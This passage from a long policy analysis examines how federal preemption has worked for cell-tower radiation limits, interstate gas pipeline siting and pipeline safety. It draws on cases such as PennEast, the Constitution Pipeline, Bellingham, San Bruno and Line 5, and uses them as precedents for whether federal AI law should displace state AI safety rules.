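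Henderson would have upheld the whole decision. She thought the studies were too tentative to require an answer and saw nothing wrong with the FCC trusting the FDA, which has a statutory duty to protect the public from radiation from electronic products. She is right that the FCC has little medical expertise. But the majority allowed it to rely on the FDA's judgment, provided that one of the two agencies explained the reasoning. The FCC lost because it had not done this fairly small amount of work. The majority suggested that a discussion like Henderson's would probably have been enough if the FCC had written it and the sources she discussed fairly represented the credible evidence.

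### Since the ruling

The court set no deadline, and the FCC has apparently still not supplied the explanation. *Feds Pressed On RFK Jr.'s Call To Study Cell Emission Risks* (Dreid, 2026) reports that Environmental Health Trust asked the FCC in April 2026 to comply with the ruling. Robert F. Kennedy Jr. was one of the lawyers on the challengers' briefs and later became Secretary of Health and Human Services, the department that includes the FDA. The FCC can therefore no longer assume that the FDA, its main scientific authority, will keep endorsing the limits with a sentence or two.

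The FCC originally adopted its exposure limits to meet its duties under the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires agencies to study the environmental effects of major federal actions. In August 2025 the FCC proposed to exempt most wireless construction from that review. PEER, an environmental advocacy group, warned that the change would also free those facilities from the exposure limits.

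The FCC's draft order *Modernizing the Commission's National Environmental Policy Act Rules* (2026), released in September, would prevent that. Under the draft, the limits would apply whether or not a project needs environmental review, based on the FCC's separate powers over radio equipment and spectrum. Companies would have to keep compliance records for as long as the equipment operates. But when one commenter asked the FCC to give the explanation for its 2019 decision, the FCC recorded the request in a footnote and ruled substantive changes to the limits outside the scope of the proceeding. On September 30 the FCC voted to pare back the environmental reviews, Law360's *FCC Eases Federal Enviro Reviews Of Broadband Projects* reports.

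A town that refused a tower over its emissions would still break federal law if the tower met the FCC's regulations. Some campaigners think the court's ruling restores towns' power over emissions because the FCC has not answered it. Wired Broadband, Inc.'s *Possible text to include in your Reply Comments*, a template for members of the public writing to the FCC, includes the argument that the agency cannot lawfully override local radiation policies until it complies with the ruling. This is a weak argument for a town to rely on, because Congress wrote the bar on local limits into the statute for any facility that meets the FCC's regulations, and the court left those regulations in place.

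### Whether local limits would have been better

The 1996 limits are now 30 years old, and clause (iv) only partly explains why nobody has properly reviewed them. Environmental law did not force a review either. The D.C. Circuit held that once an agency has assessed a regulation's effects and adopted it, it need not redo the assessment, even if the assessment is out of date. Earlier challengers also lost in court, in 2000 and 2004, partly because judges let the FCC rely on other agencies to monitor the science.

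The clause removed a further source of pressure on the FCC. Without it, a state health department could have adopted a different limit and published its reasons, which the FCC would have found harder to ignore than a comment in a record of more than 10,500 pages. Boston and Philadelphia raised concerns in the FCC's inquiry, but they could only comment. Nobody can show that a state would have acted or that the FCC would have responded. The record supports the narrower point that a uniform limit can be reasonable and still go decades without a properly reasoned review when no other government may set a different one.

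The delay may have done little harm to health. When ICNIRP revised its guidelines in 2020, it kept its whole-body limit and its limit for phones held to the head, so a careful American review might well have left the limits nearly unchanged. So far, the main harm is that Americans worried about the limits have never received a proper answer.

Defenders of the clause reply, with some justification, that local limits would have reflected fear more than evidence. The FCC described the vast majority of the filings in its inquiry as unscientific. About 200 came from people who said they or their relatives suffered from radiation sickness, and the challengers also relied on a self-published report that Henderson called widely discredited. A town council with no toxicologist on staff, facing a room full of residents who reported such illness, could easily have picked a limit with no scientific basis.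 Carriers would then have had to design one network around many such limits. Because the clause has prevented localities from setting limits, there is no American record to test this prediction.

Even if the prediction is right, it is only a reason to keep zoning boards from setting emission limits. The FCC should still have to explain its own limits, and Congress could have required that without giving towns any power. The 1996 Act set a deadline for the FCC to issue the limits but no date for revisiting them.

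## How do federal gas pipeline certificates override state and local siting?

Under Section 7 of the Natural Gas Act of 1938, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) decides whether a company may build an interstate gas pipeline and where it will run. A town may refuse a cell tower if it follows the federal rules, but it has no comparable power over these pipelines. New York and New Jersey have nevertheless delayed federally approved pipelines for years, using a power over water quality that Congress left to the states.

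### From application to condemnation

The company applies to FERC for a certificate of public convenience and necessity. Landowners, towns, states and rival pipeline companies may intervene, which makes them parties to the case and lets them appeal. A state that objects to the route therefore takes part as one of many parties.

The statute requires FERC to grant the certificate if the applicant is able and willing to do the work and the "present or future public convenience and necessity" requires it. Congress did not define that phrase, so FERC set out a test in a 1999 policy statement. Under that test, the company's existing customers may not subsidize the new line. FERC then considers whether the company has tried to limit harm to those customers, competing pipelines, and the landowners and communities along the route. FERC weighs any remaining harm against the project's public benefits.

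Developers usually show need with a precedent agreement, a contract in which a customer commits to buy space in a pipeline before it is built. In August 2025, for example, FERC reapproved the Northeast Supply Enhancement (NESE), a line to bring gas to New York City through New Jersey and New York Harbor. FERC based its finding of need on precedent agreements and market studies, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Reauthorizes Transco's Northeast Pipeline Project* (2025). Such contracts are weaker evidence when the customer is affiliated with the builder. In 2021 the D.C. Circuit threw out the certificate for a pipeline serving St. Louis because FERC had relied on a single contract of that kind.

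Federal law also requires FERC to study the project's environmental effects and compare alternatives, but it does not forbid FERC to approve a damaging project. For NESE, FERC reused its 2019 review because it concluded that conditions along the route had not changed.

The certificate comes with conditions. NESE's original certificate barred construction until the company had "all applicable authorizations required under federal law (or evidence of waiver thereof)", according to the order reviving the project (FERC, 2025). States issue some of those authorizations.

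Congress gave certificate holders the power of eminent domain in 1947. Before then, a company with a federal certificate might still be unable to build because some states would not let it use their condemnation laws. Now, if the company and a landowner cannot agree on a price, it can go to court to take the land for compensation. The landowner can dispute the amount there, but not whether the public needs the pipeline.

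A company can often use this power before it has its other permits. In early 2016, crews for the Constitution Pipeline, a planned line from Pennsylvania to upstate New York, cut down trees on a Pennsylvania family's maple farm. Weeks later, New York refused the project a water permit, and nobody has built the pipeline.

FERC rarely rejects an application. A House oversight subcommittee reported in 2020 that FERC had approved about a thousand gas projects over two decades and rejected only a handful. In 2016 it rejected an Oregon pipeline that had no customers under contract, but it approved a later version. The approval rate somewhat exaggerates FERC's leniency, because companies withdraw weak projects and FERC can require changes to a route. Still, a state that wants to stop a pipeline has little reason to expect FERC to reject it.

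### Which state and local permits fall

In *Schneidewind v. ANR Pipeline* (1988), the Supreme Court unanimously held that Michigan could not require interstate gas pipeline companies to get state approval before issuing long-term securities. The Court reasoned that federal law occupied the field of interstate gas transportation, so Michigan could not regulate the companies' rates and facilities indirectly through their finances. FERC and lower courts also rely on the case in disputes over pipeline routes and construction permits, although it involved neither.

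The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, applied the same reasoning to siting in *National Fuel Gas Supply v. Public Service Commission* (1990). New York required large gas lines to get a state certificate of environmental compatibility and public need. The court held that the state could not require one for an interstate pipeline, because FERC already had authority to consider a site's environmental effects and a state review could delay or block what FERC had approved.

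Federal law therefore preempts state requirements for a siting certificate, as well as local zoning rules that would prevent construction. In its orders, FERC commonly encourages companies to cooperate with state and local agencies, but says those agencies may not use their own laws to prohibit or unreasonably delay a project. In practice, a company may apply for a county permit and accept reasonable conditions, knowing that the county cannot refuse.

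### What the states kept

The Natural Gas Act has a savings clause that preserves states' rights under three federal environmental laws, on coastal zones, air pollution and water pollution. For pipelines, the most important of these rights comes from section 401 of the Clean Water Act. A company that needs a federal permit for work that may discharge anything into protected waters must first ask the state to certify that the work will meet water quality requirements. If the state refuses, the federal agency may not issue the permit. Because a long pipeline almost always crosses streams and wetlands, a refusal can stop the whole project.

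Under Section 401, a state waives its right to object if it does not act within a reasonable period, which cannot exceed one year. A company may challenge a refusal directly in a federal appeals court.

Water certification is closer to safety authority than to siting authority, since it concerns how a company builds and what ends up in the water. New York used it that way in NESE's permits, which S&P Global reports required the company to bury the pipe at least about 4 feet below the sea floor, limit the sediment it stirs up, and provide about $23.5 million in mitigation. But refusing certification has the same effect as a siting veto. Eno Center for Transportation's *House Passes Broad Clean Water Act Changes* notes that states have used these certifications to prevent pipeline construction.

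### PennEast

PennEast was a planned 116-mile pipeline from northeastern Pennsylvania to New Jersey. FERC approved it in January 2018, and the company went to court to take the land it needed. New Jersey held interests in 42 of the parcels, including many easements that protected farmland or open space. It argued that a private company could not sue a state in federal court without the state's consent, and an appeals court agreed.

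The Supreme Court reversed that decision 5–4 in June 2021. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the states had given up their immunity from federal eminent domain when they joined the Union, and that Congress could pass that power on to a private company. Justice Barrett argued in dissent that Congress was exercising its power to regulate interstate commerce, which does not normally let it authorize private suits against states.

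PennEast cancelled the project that September, saying it still lacked some permits, including New Jersey's water quality certification. Winning the right to take the state's land had not given it permission to build across the state's streams.

### The Constitution Pipeline

In December 2014, FERC approved the Constitution Pipeline, a 125-mile line that would cross about 250 streams in New York. The state's Department of Environmental Conservation refused water certification in 2016 because the company had not supplied information needed to show that water quality would be safe, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *Proposed 125-mile Constitution Pipeline to receive $42 million in taxpayer funding* (2026). The Second Circuit upheld the refusal in 2017, finding that the state had reasonably asked for details such as whether the company could tunnel under particular streams instead of digging trenches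 through them.

The company, controlled by the pipeline operator Williams, then argued that New York had missed the one-year deadline. It had twice withdrawn and resubmitted its application, and the state had restarted the one-year period each time. RTO Insider's *FERC Upholds New York Denial of Constitution Pipeline* reports that FERC at first rejected the company's argument. In 2019 the D.C. Circuit ruled in a dam case that a state and an applicant could not extend the deadline by agreeing that the applicant would keep withdrawing and resubmitting the same request. FERC then reversed itself and found that New York had waived its power.

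Williams cancelled the project anyway in February 2020, saying that the expected return no longer justified the risk. New York's refusal had delayed the project by almost four years, and FERC set the refusal aside too late to save it.

Williams revived the Constitution pipeline in 2025 with President Trump's support. In December, according to PolicyRisk's summary, it asked FERC to reissue the old certificate and reaffirm that New York had waived its power over water quality. New York replied that a 2022 appeals court decision required FERC to dismiss the request, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *New York environmental regulators seek dismissal of Constitution Pipeline* (2026). Anchondo (2026) reports in *New York pushes FERC to dismiss Constitution pipeline petition* that the two sides also disagree about whether Williams must file a new application.

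Williams had also reapplied to New York, but withdrew those applications in late 2025 after the state found three of them incomplete. In October 2026 the governor's spokesperson said the state had no proposal before it, while Williams said it was still pursuing state permits (Dalban 2026, *As Trump Backs a Gas Pipeline*). The Department of Energy has pledged up to $42 million toward permitting and other work before construction.

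FERC's staff issued an environmental assessment in August 2026, and NYPIRG's *As FERC's Deadline for Public Comment on the Environmental Assessment* (2026) gives November 19 as the deadline for federal authorization. On December 2, opponents still described Williams as asking FERC to revive the old application and said that no utility had agreed to buy the gas (Catskill Mountainkeeper's *After BAAJA, NY Electeds Must Stop Trump's Constitution Pipeline Giveaway* (2026)). If so, the project is weak under FERC's own test of need, regardless of its effect on New York's streams.

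Critics say New York's decisions on pipeline permits were not really about water. *New York Again Tries To Block Constitution Pipeline* (JD Supra) argues that by withholding certification, the state was in effect setting oil and gas policy for all of New England. The court's 2017 ruling weakens that criticism for Constitution, because the missing information did concern streams. NESE gives the critics more support, and suggests that a water permit can be both a real environmental decision and something to bargain with. New York had rejected that project over water quality, then approved it in November 2025, months after the Trump administration had briefly halted an offshore wind farm near New York City. Trump says Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to let pipelines proceed in exchange for support for offshore wind, which Hochul's spokesperson denies. The Second Circuit upheld New York's NESE permit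 in August 2026, finding that the regulators had justified their change of position (Law360's *2nd Circ. Backs NY Water Permit For Pipeline Project*).

### Oil pipelines, which need the states

Interstate oil pipelines are built much like gas pipelines, but the siting law is different. FERC regulates their rates, but no federal agency issues a general siting certificate for them or gives them eminent domain. A company has to satisfy each state on the route and rely on state condemnation law. It may also need federal permits, for instance to cross a wetland, federal land or an international border.

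This arrangement lets a single state block a pipeline. In 2015 Georgia refused to certify the Palmetto Pipeline, a planned 360-mile line for gasoline and other fuels, so its developer could not condemn land there. The developer suspended the project the next year. Georgia did not need to find any threat to its water, whereas New York had to give a water-quality reason that would hold up in federal court.

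But state siting has not prevented long oil pipelines. The Dakota Access Pipeline runs about 1,170 miles through four states, all of which approved it. It entered service in June 2017, about three years after its developer announced it. The best-known dispute over it concerned federal permission to cross under a reservoir. Keystone XL, a planned oil line from Canada, faced long disputes over its route in Nebraska, but the project ended in 2021 because President Biden revoked its federal permit to cross the border.

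### What exclusive siting achieved

The United States has about 300,000 miles of gas transmission pipelines, including lines within single states, and more than 200,000 miles of pipelines for oil and other hazardous liquids. The gas network is larger, but we can't tell from these totals how much federal siting contributed. Oil can travel by ship, rail and truck, while gas on land depends almost entirely on pipelines. Many oil lines also run through states that produce oil and welcome the business, whereas the hardest gas disputes have been in the Northeast, where states have less to gain from drilling.

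The 1947 amendment is better evidence because it removed a specific obstacle by letting companies with federal certificates get land they had been unable to get. Exclusive federal siting also lets a company go through one main proceeding instead of several. The Government Accountability Office found in 2013 that recent interstate projects had taken an average of 558 days from the start of FERC's preliminary review to a certificate. The federal system probably makes construction easier for most projects, though nobody can say how many of the same lines the states would have approved.

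Federal certificates have worked less well where opposition is strong. The Mountain Valley Pipeline, a 303-mile gas line through West Virginia and Virginia, received its certificate in October 2017 but did not enter service until June 2024. Both states had granted water certification, but opponents won a series of court rulings against other federal permits, including permission to cross a national forest, and the cost more than doubled. Construction finished only after Congress ordered agencies to issue the remaining approvals and restricted further lawsuits. The Dakota Access pipeline was almost four times as long and took less than half the time, although it faced a shorter court fight and friendlier states.

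These cases are unusually well known, so we can infer little from them about the average pipeline. But they fit Ostrow's point that opposition continues after preemption. Opponents turned to the permits that were still required, and delaying a project for several years can be as effective as vetoing it.

The federal government is now trying to narrow the states' remaining power. On December 2, 2026, the Environmental Protection Agency issued a rule on section 401 that sharply limits states' ability to block pipelines and other energy projects, according to SEJ's *E.P.A. Limits States' Ability to Block Pipelines* (2026). The agency says the rule returns certification to "its proper statutory purpose, protecting water quality" (EPA 2026). The next day Trump signed the permitting package that the House had passed on December 1 (Portuondo 2026, *Trump signs permitting bill into law*). The package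 amends section 401 itself. C2ES Action (2026), which supported the bill, acknowledged that seventeen state attorneys general had raised legal concerns about it in November. The amendment is likely to outlast the rule, since a later administration can rewrite a rule without Congress. States that rely on a savings clause in a federal AI law would face the same risk, because Congress may take away the power the clause preserves once they use it to block something important.

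## Did federal control of interstate pipeline safety weaken protection?

A FERC certificate determines where an interstate gas pipeline runs, but the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), part of the Department of Transportation, writes the rules for building, testing and operating it. States may not add to those rules for interstate lines. This ban is a closer precedent for displacing state AI safety laws than any siting law is, because it also displaces state authority over safety. Federal control probably improved safety where state rules had been weak or missing. But it also blocked some local demands supported by engineering evidence, and federal rules on known dangers sometimes came a decade after the accidents that prompted them. No one knows how many accidents the blocked demands would have prevented.

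### Which pipelines a state may regulate

The Pipeline Safety Act combines a 1968 statute on natural gas with a 1979 statute on oil and other hazardous liquids. Under its preemption clause (49 U.S.C. § 60104(c)), a state may not "adopt or continue in force" safety standards for an interstate pipeline. For an intrastate pipeline, a state may set stricter standards than the federal ones if they are compatible with the federal minimum and the state has a current certification from the Department of Transportation.

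The department may still authorize a state agency to inspect interstate lines on its behalf, but the inspectors check for violations of federal standards and cannot apply the state's own. States may also enforce "one-call" programs, which require people to give notice before they dig near a pipeline.

The Act gives the department no power to "prescribe the location or routing of a pipeline facility". States mostly decide the routes of carbon dioxide lines, as they do for oil. Iowa can therefore choose which farms an interstate carbon dioxide line crosses, but not how thick its steel must be. Congress later followed the same pattern for underground gas storage. It let states add safety rules for intrastate sites and gave the federal regulator no power over where storage sites go.

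Another subsection protects old pipelines. A new federal standard on design, construction or initial testing does not apply to a pipeline that already exists.

### What the first federal rules replaced

Before 1968, no federal agency had general authority over gas pipeline safety. Many states relied on an engineering code the industry had helped write, and some had no rules. Pressure for a federal law grew after a gas pipeline exploded near Natchitoches, Louisiana, in 1965 and killed 17 people. The 1968 Act required the Department of Transportation to adopt each state's existing standards as temporary federal ones. Where a state had none, the department was to use standards common to most of the states that had them. Permanent federal rules followed in 1970 and drew heavily on the engineering code.

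The first federal rules therefore changed little in states that already enforced the code and raised protection in the others. They reduced protection only where a state had required more than the code.

In 1953, Michigan let a company lay two oil pipes across the Straits of Mackinac, where Lakes Huron and Michigan meet, on conditions that went into detail. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Michigan held in *Enbridge Energy v. Whitmer* (2025) that the state can no longer enforce them. The decision lists the conditions, which required the company to X-ray every welded joint, wrap the steel in protective layers and leave no more than 75 feet of pipe unsupported. After a leak, the company could not restart the pipeline until a two-hour pressure test showed that nothing was escaping. Michigan wrote these terms for a particular stretch of lakebed with strong currents, and a national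 minimum is unlikely to be so specific.

### Bellingham and Seattle's pressure test

On June 10, 1999, the Olympic Pipe Line Company's interstate gasoline pipeline ruptured in Bellingham, Washington. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Pipeline Accident Report* (2002) puts the spill at about 237,000 gallons. The gasoline ran into a creek, ignited about an hour and a half later and burned along a mile and a half of the creek. Two 10-year-old boys and an 18-year-old died, and the damage was at least $45 million. Excavators had damaged the pipe years earlier. Olympic's own inspections later detected something wrong there, but the company did not dig up the pipe to check.

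The federal regulator responded quickly on this pipeline. Eight days after the rupture, it issued an order that led to limits on operating pressure. Seven years later, Olympic still needed PHMSA's permission to raise the pressure.

Bellingham also had some power over Olympic, because the company had let its right-of-way contract lapse. The city refused to let the pipeline reopen without conditions, and the closure of nearly two years was the longest pipeline shutdown up to that time, according to Cascadia Daily News' *Bellingham's tragedy was pivotal moment for national, state pipeline safety rules*. Olympic agreed to give the city some safety oversight and to run a hydrostatic test, in which the operator fills the pipe with water at above-normal pressure so that a weak pipe leaks water instead of fuel. Olympic tested sections in three cities, and part of the pipe split along a lengthwise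 seam in every test, as Judge Gould (2006) recounts in *Olympic Pipe Line v. City of Seattle*.

Seattle wanted the same test on a 12-mile branch of the system that passes schools and homes. Its own contract with Olympic had expired, and it had hired a consultant to look for weaknesses in the line. Olympic refused, and in June 2003 Seattle threatened to shut the branch down. The federal Office of Pipeline Safety then told the city that the branch met federal standards and did not need the test.

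Olympic sued and won. The Ninth Circuit did not have to decide whether the branch was interstate, because Seattle had no federal certification and so could not set safety rules for either kind of line. The city pointed out that Olympic had agreed to safety terms in its contract, but Judge Gould answered that a company cannot waive preemption because it is a power of the federal government. In 1987 the same court had allowed Santa Monica to put safety terms in a contract for a pipeline it assumed was intrastate, but in 1992 Congress limited that power to certified state authorities.

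Seattle's request was reasonable after three failures in three tests. The federal office may have had sound technical reasons for disagreeing, since the branch was a separate pipe, but the opinion includes only the office's conclusion. Seattle could not compel the test, so the case does not show whether the branch had the same flaw.

### San Bruno, where the state was in charge

On September 9, 2010, a gas pipeline exploded in San Bruno, California, killing eight people and destroying 38 homes. The line was intrastate. California's utility regulator oversaw it and could have imposed stricter rules than the federal ones.

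The owner, Pacific Gas and Electric, had installed the pipe in 1956 with badly welded seams, and its records wrongly described the pipe as seamless. A pressure test would probably have exposed the defect, but both California and the federal government had exempted older pipelines from testing. Federal investigators mainly blamed the company, but they also faulted both exemptions and the state regulator, which had failed to notice the weaknesses in the company's inspection program.

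San Bruno is good evidence that states with the power to be stricter won't necessarily use it well. California's response to the explosion is more favorable to state control. In June 2011, nine months after the explosion, the state ordered its gas companies to draw up plans to test or replace every transmission line without an adequate pressure test on record. The comparable federal rule came out in October 2019 and gives companies until 2035 to finish. If San Bruno's pipe had been interstate, California could not have issued its order for that line.

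### How long the federal rules took

The table gives the time from each disaster to the main federal rules that followed it.

| Disaster | Federal rule | Issued | Time after disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bellingham, June 1999 | Regular inspection and repair of oil and fuel lines in sensitive areas, for large operators | December 2000 | 1½ years |
| | The same, for smaller operators | January 2002 | 2½ years |
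| | Similar rules for gas transmission lines | December 2003 | 4½ years |
| San Bruno, September 2010 | Checks on the safe pressure of older gas lines | October 2019 | 9 years |
| | Fast-closing shutoff valves on large new or replaced lines | April 2022 | 11½ years |
| | Stronger repair and corrosion rules for gas lines | August 2022 | 12 years |

The regulator issued rules fairly quickly after Bellingham, but it had started late. In 1992 Congress had given the Department of Transportation until 1995 to consider requiring periodic inspections in sensitive areas. In 2000 the Government Accountability Office reported that the department's pipeline office had left nearly half of the requirements Congress had imposed since 1988 unmet.

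The valve rule also shows how much the exemption for old pipelines matters. Pacific Gas and Electric took about an hour and a half to stop the gas at San Bruno, and faster valves would have shortened the fire. But the 2022 rule covers only new and replaced pipe, so it would not have required them on that line, which dated from 1956.

These intervals do not show how much slower federal regulation is than state regulation in general, because a federal rule covers the whole country and must survive a cost-benefit analysis and possible lawsuits, while California was dealing with a handful of companies after a disaster in the state. Most other states did not quickly copy California's testing order for their own intrastate lines, so ending preemption would have helped only in states that wanted to act.

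### How far states go beyond the federal minimum

Many states use their power over intrastate lines. The National Association of Pipeline Safety Representatives, which represents state regulators, publishes a compendium of more than a thousand state requirements and initiatives that exceed the federal rules. Washington strengthened its program after Bellingham. Its regulations cover the design, construction, operation and repair of oil and fuel lines and, according to Gould, meet or exceed the federal ones.

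The compendium is better evidence that states want to add rules than that those rules prevent accidents. Many entries concern reporting, record-keeping or the small gas mains that serve homes, and a minor paperwork rule counts as much as a major testing requirement. Still, pipeline companies have operated for decades under many different state rules. This weakens the claim that any variation between states would be unworkable, though an intrastate operator usually has to follow only one state's rules.

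PHMSA's accident reports record whether a line was interstate or intrastate, but comparing the two accident rates would show little about the effect of preemption. Intrastate lines include nearly all the local gas mains, which run under city streets and account for most pipeline deaths. Even among large transmission lines, the two groups differ in age, diameter, pressure and the number of people living nearby. Federal minimum standards also apply to both, and state inspectors check some interstate lines on the federal government's behalf. A useful study would compare similar pipes before and after particular states tightened their rules, with interstate lines in the same states as a control.

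### Carbon dioxide pipelines

In February 2020, after heavy rain, a landslide broke an interstate carbon dioxide pipeline near Satartia, Mississippi. A cloud of carbon dioxide, which is heavier than air and can suffocate people, drifted into the village. Car engines stalled for lack of oxygen. About 200 people evacuated and 45 went to the hospital, but nobody died. PHMSA found that the operator, Denbury, had underestimated how far a release could spread and had not told local emergency responders about the rupture.

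PHMSA announced proposed rules for carbon dioxide pipelines in January 2025, almost five years after the accident. They would have required better modeling of how a leak spreads, as well as training and equipment for local responders. The agency withdrew the proposal within days, when the incoming Trump administration froze pending regulations. California later passed a law requiring its fire marshal to write safety rules based on the withdrawn draft, but only for pipelines that run entirely within the state.

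Two Iowa counties, Shelby and Story, had already tried to regulate an interstate line, a carbon dioxide pipeline that Summit Carbon Solutions planned across five states. Both counties required minimum distances from buildings (setbacks) and emergency plans, and Shelby also regulated abandoned pipelines. In June 2025 a federal appeals court held that the Pipeline Safety Act preempted all of these provisions. In *Couser v. Shelby County*, Judge Benton (2025) wrote that states may not regulate the safety of interstate lines, even to supplement the federal rules.

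The setbacks were the hardest part of the case because they determine where a pipeline may go. Other appeals courts had upheld similar local rules. The Fifth Circuit allowed a Texas city to keep gas compressor stations away from other buildings because the city mainly wanted to spare neighborhoods the noise and ugliness, and any effect on safety was incidental. The Iowa setbacks applied in remote areas as well as built-up ones and were larger for places such as schools and nursing homes, which Benton took as evidence that safety was their main purpose. He also read the Act's routing clause narrowly, writing that it stops PHMSA from dictating a route but not from adopting safety standards that relate to location.

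Judge Jane Kelly called the question close but would have upheld the setbacks as ordinary land-use rules partly motivated by safety. Her view seems more practical. Under the majority's test, a county may keep a pipeline away from a school because of the pipeline's appearance, but it risks losing in court if it cites danger. Story County had already replaced an openly safety-based ordinance with one it said "doesn't have to do with safety". The test thus encourages governments to hide their reasons, which makes those reasons harder for courts to review.

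The judges, including Kelly, all agreed that federal law preempted the counties' emergency plan requirements. Shelby County had asked Summit to explain how it would work with the county's police and first responders in an emergency. Poor communication with responders was one of the failures at Satartia, and PHMSA's withdrawn proposal addressed the same problem. The counties therefore lost the power to require this cooperation after the federal government had dropped its own plan to strengthen it, although the older federal rules on emergency planning still applied.

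The ruling left some room for the state. Benton distinguished safety standards, which are preempted, from "safety considerations", which remain lawful. A state commission like Iowa's, which had approved Summit's route after a long hearing, can presumably still weigh the danger to a school when it chooses between routes, but a rule that sets a fixed distance for every pipeline is much more likely to be struck down.

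The counties asked the Supreme Court to resolve what Shelby County's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2025) called an "entrenched circuit conflict". The Court declined to hear the case on January 12, 2026 (SCOTUSblog, *Shelby County v. Couser*). Shelby County repealed its ordinance the next month (KDSN Radio, *Shelby County Repeals Carbon Pipeline Ordinance After U.S. Supreme Court Declines Case*, 2026).

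### Line 5

The two pipes that Michigan allowed across the Straits of Mackinac in 1953 are part of Line 5, a 645-mile pipeline that now belongs to the Canadian company Enbridge. It carries up to 540,000 barrels of oil and natural gas liquids a day from Wisconsin through Michigan to Ontario. In 2018 a ship's anchor struck the pipes and dented them in at least three places. In November 2020, Governor Gretchen Whitmer and the head of the state's natural resources department revoked the easement, the state's permission to use the lakebed, and ordered Enbridge to stop using the crossing within 180 days.

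Michigan argued that it was protecting its property and the public's rights in the Great Lakes. It said it was not setting a safety standard, which it took to mean technical requirements for designing or running a pipeline. Judge Robert Jonker rejected that argument on December 17, 2025. The state's notice had justified the shutdown by citing the risk of a spill, and he held that an order to stop operating a pipeline plainly regulates its operation. He wrote that the officials might be right about the danger, "but it was not their call to make". The Justice Department had supported Enbridge, warning that states could otherwise regulate safety "under the guise of" decisions about location.

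PHMSA, the federal regulator, has the power to shut Line 5 itself. Enbridge's spokesperson said after the ruling that PHMSA had taken no action against the pipeline, and offered this as evidence that the line is safe (Michigan Public, 2025). But PHMSA might also have taken no action because it judged the risk differently from Michigan or gave it less attention, and outsiders cannot easily tell which explanation is right. National rules are also poorly suited to a hazard that depends on shipping traffic, currents and the value of one particular body of water.

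Whitmer has appealed to the Sixth Circuit, as Bloomberg Law's *Michigan Governor Appeals Loss Over Enbridge’s Line 5 Regulation* (2026) reports. Jonker also ruled that the shutdown interfered with US foreign policy, because Canada had invoked a 1977 pipeline treaty. The appeals court could uphold his decision on that ground without deciding the scope of the Pipeline Safety Act.

A 2019 lawsuit by Michigan's attorney general also seeks to close the crossing. Enbridge tried to move the case to federal court but missed a 30-day deadline, and in April 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously kept it in state court, according to E&E News' *Enbridge loses Supreme Court bid to transfer Michigan pipeline fight*. The decision did not address preemption, so Enbridge can still raise it as a defense.

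Michigan has more control over Enbridge's plan to replace the crossing with a pipeline in a tunnel under the lakebed. State regulators approved the tunnel in 2023, but in July 2026 the Michigan Supreme Court ordered them to reconsider because they had not examined whether a tunnel would keep the pipeline running longer and so do more environmental harm (Collins, 2026, *Michigan Supreme Court rejects permit for Enbridge oil pipeline under Great Lakes*). The federal government granted a permit in August, but construction could not start without the state permit (House, 2026, *Where things stand in Michigan’s Line 5 saga*). In late November, Whitmer told the state's environmental agency to suspend action on its tunnel permits (Michigan Advance, 2026, *Whitmer orders state to pause Line 5 tunnel permits over legal concerns*). By December 4, Michigan had denied Enbridge an essential permit (Mattalian,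 2026, *Line 5 Pipeline Permit Challenges Continue Across the Great Lakes*).

For now, Michigan can block the tunnel but cannot close the pipeline on the lakebed. Enbridge says the tunnel would greatly reduce the chance of a spill. If Enbridge is right, the division of powers has left the more dangerous option in place. The tunnel's opponents would rather have no oil crossing the Straits at all, but Jonker's ruling prevents that.

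A landowner whose agreement has expired is in a stronger position. Line 5 also crosses the Bad River Band's reservation in Wisconsin, where Enbridge's rights to some parcels ran out in 2013. In July 2026 the Seventh Circuit upheld a ruling that Enbridge is trespassing there, though it sent back a $5.2 million award and the timeline for removing the pipeline, according to Law360's *Enbridge Loses 7th Circ. Wis. Trespass Row, Gets $5.2M Redo*. Jonker distinguished the tribe's case because Michigan's easement has no expiration date. A permit that the state must renew therefore gives it more protection than permanent permission with safety conditions, which the state may be unable to enforce.

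### One expert regulator or several

Supporters of exclusive federal control argue that a pipeline is a single system. Changing the pressure in one state affects the flow in the next, and an operator that answers to many governments could face contradictory orders. In a 1987 case that Gould quotes, a federal court noted that hazardous liquid pipelines ran through 21 states and vast numbers of properties, and that letting each landowner set safety standards would defeat Congress's goal of a national standard. Another argument is that local governments often lack the necessary expertise. Seattle had to hire a consultant to assess its pipeline, and few counties employ anyone who can.

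This is a good argument against thousands of local safety codes, but a weaker one against stricter rules from certified states. Those states already employ pipeline inspectors, and the federal government lets some of them inspect interstate lines. Many safety measures can also vary by state without disrupting the whole system. A company can inspect its pipe more often in Washington than in Oregon, or give an Iowa sheriff a better emergency plan. Uniformity matters more for operating pressure and for equipment that must work the same way along the whole route.

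Critics of federal control point to PHMSA's slow rulemaking after the San Bruno explosion and to its small size. In recent years the agency has had a little over 200 inspection and enforcement staff for a national network of about three million miles, and it relies on state agencies to oversee most of that mileage. If PHMSA falls behind, a state cannot set its own safety rules for interstate lines to compensate.

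Defenders of federal control can answer that Congress could hire more inspectors and set firmer deadlines without letting states write rules. They can also cite San Bruno, where the state had the authority and missed the problem. More staff would help, but deadlines have a poor record. A law signed in January 2012 gave the department two years to act on shutoff valves, and the rule took ten years.

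Federal railroad law also aims for national uniformity, but it lets a state adopt a stricter rule for an "essentially local safety hazard" if the rule is compatible with federal law and does not unreasonably burden interstate commerce. The Pipeline Safety Act has no such exception for interstate lines. With such an exception, Michigan could have argued that two aging pipes under a busy shipping lane were a local hazard, and a court could have weighed the danger against the cost of closing them.

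## Why did federal siting power over transmission lines produce so little?

The Energy Policy Act of 2005 gave the federal government two new powers over the electric grid by adding two sections to the Federal Power Act. Section 216 lets FERC approve some interstate transmission lines after a state has failed to, and section 215 made the industry's voluntary reliability standards binding. FERC has never issued a permit under section 216, but utilities across the country have had to obey the reliability standards since 2007. Two court defeats explain part of the difference. Section 216 also required several governments and a willing developer to act in sequence, and it did not settle who would pay for a line.

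### Why states kept control of power lines

When Congress passed the Federal Power Act in 1935, most utilities generated electricity fairly close to their customers, and state commissions already regulated them. The Act gave a federal commission power over interstate transmission rates and left siting to the states. Gas fields, by contrast, were often several states away from the cities they supplied. For decades, FERC could therefore certify gas pipelines but had no authority to site power lines, as Swanstrom and Jolivert explain in *DOE Transmission Corridor Designations & FERC Backstop Siting Authority*.

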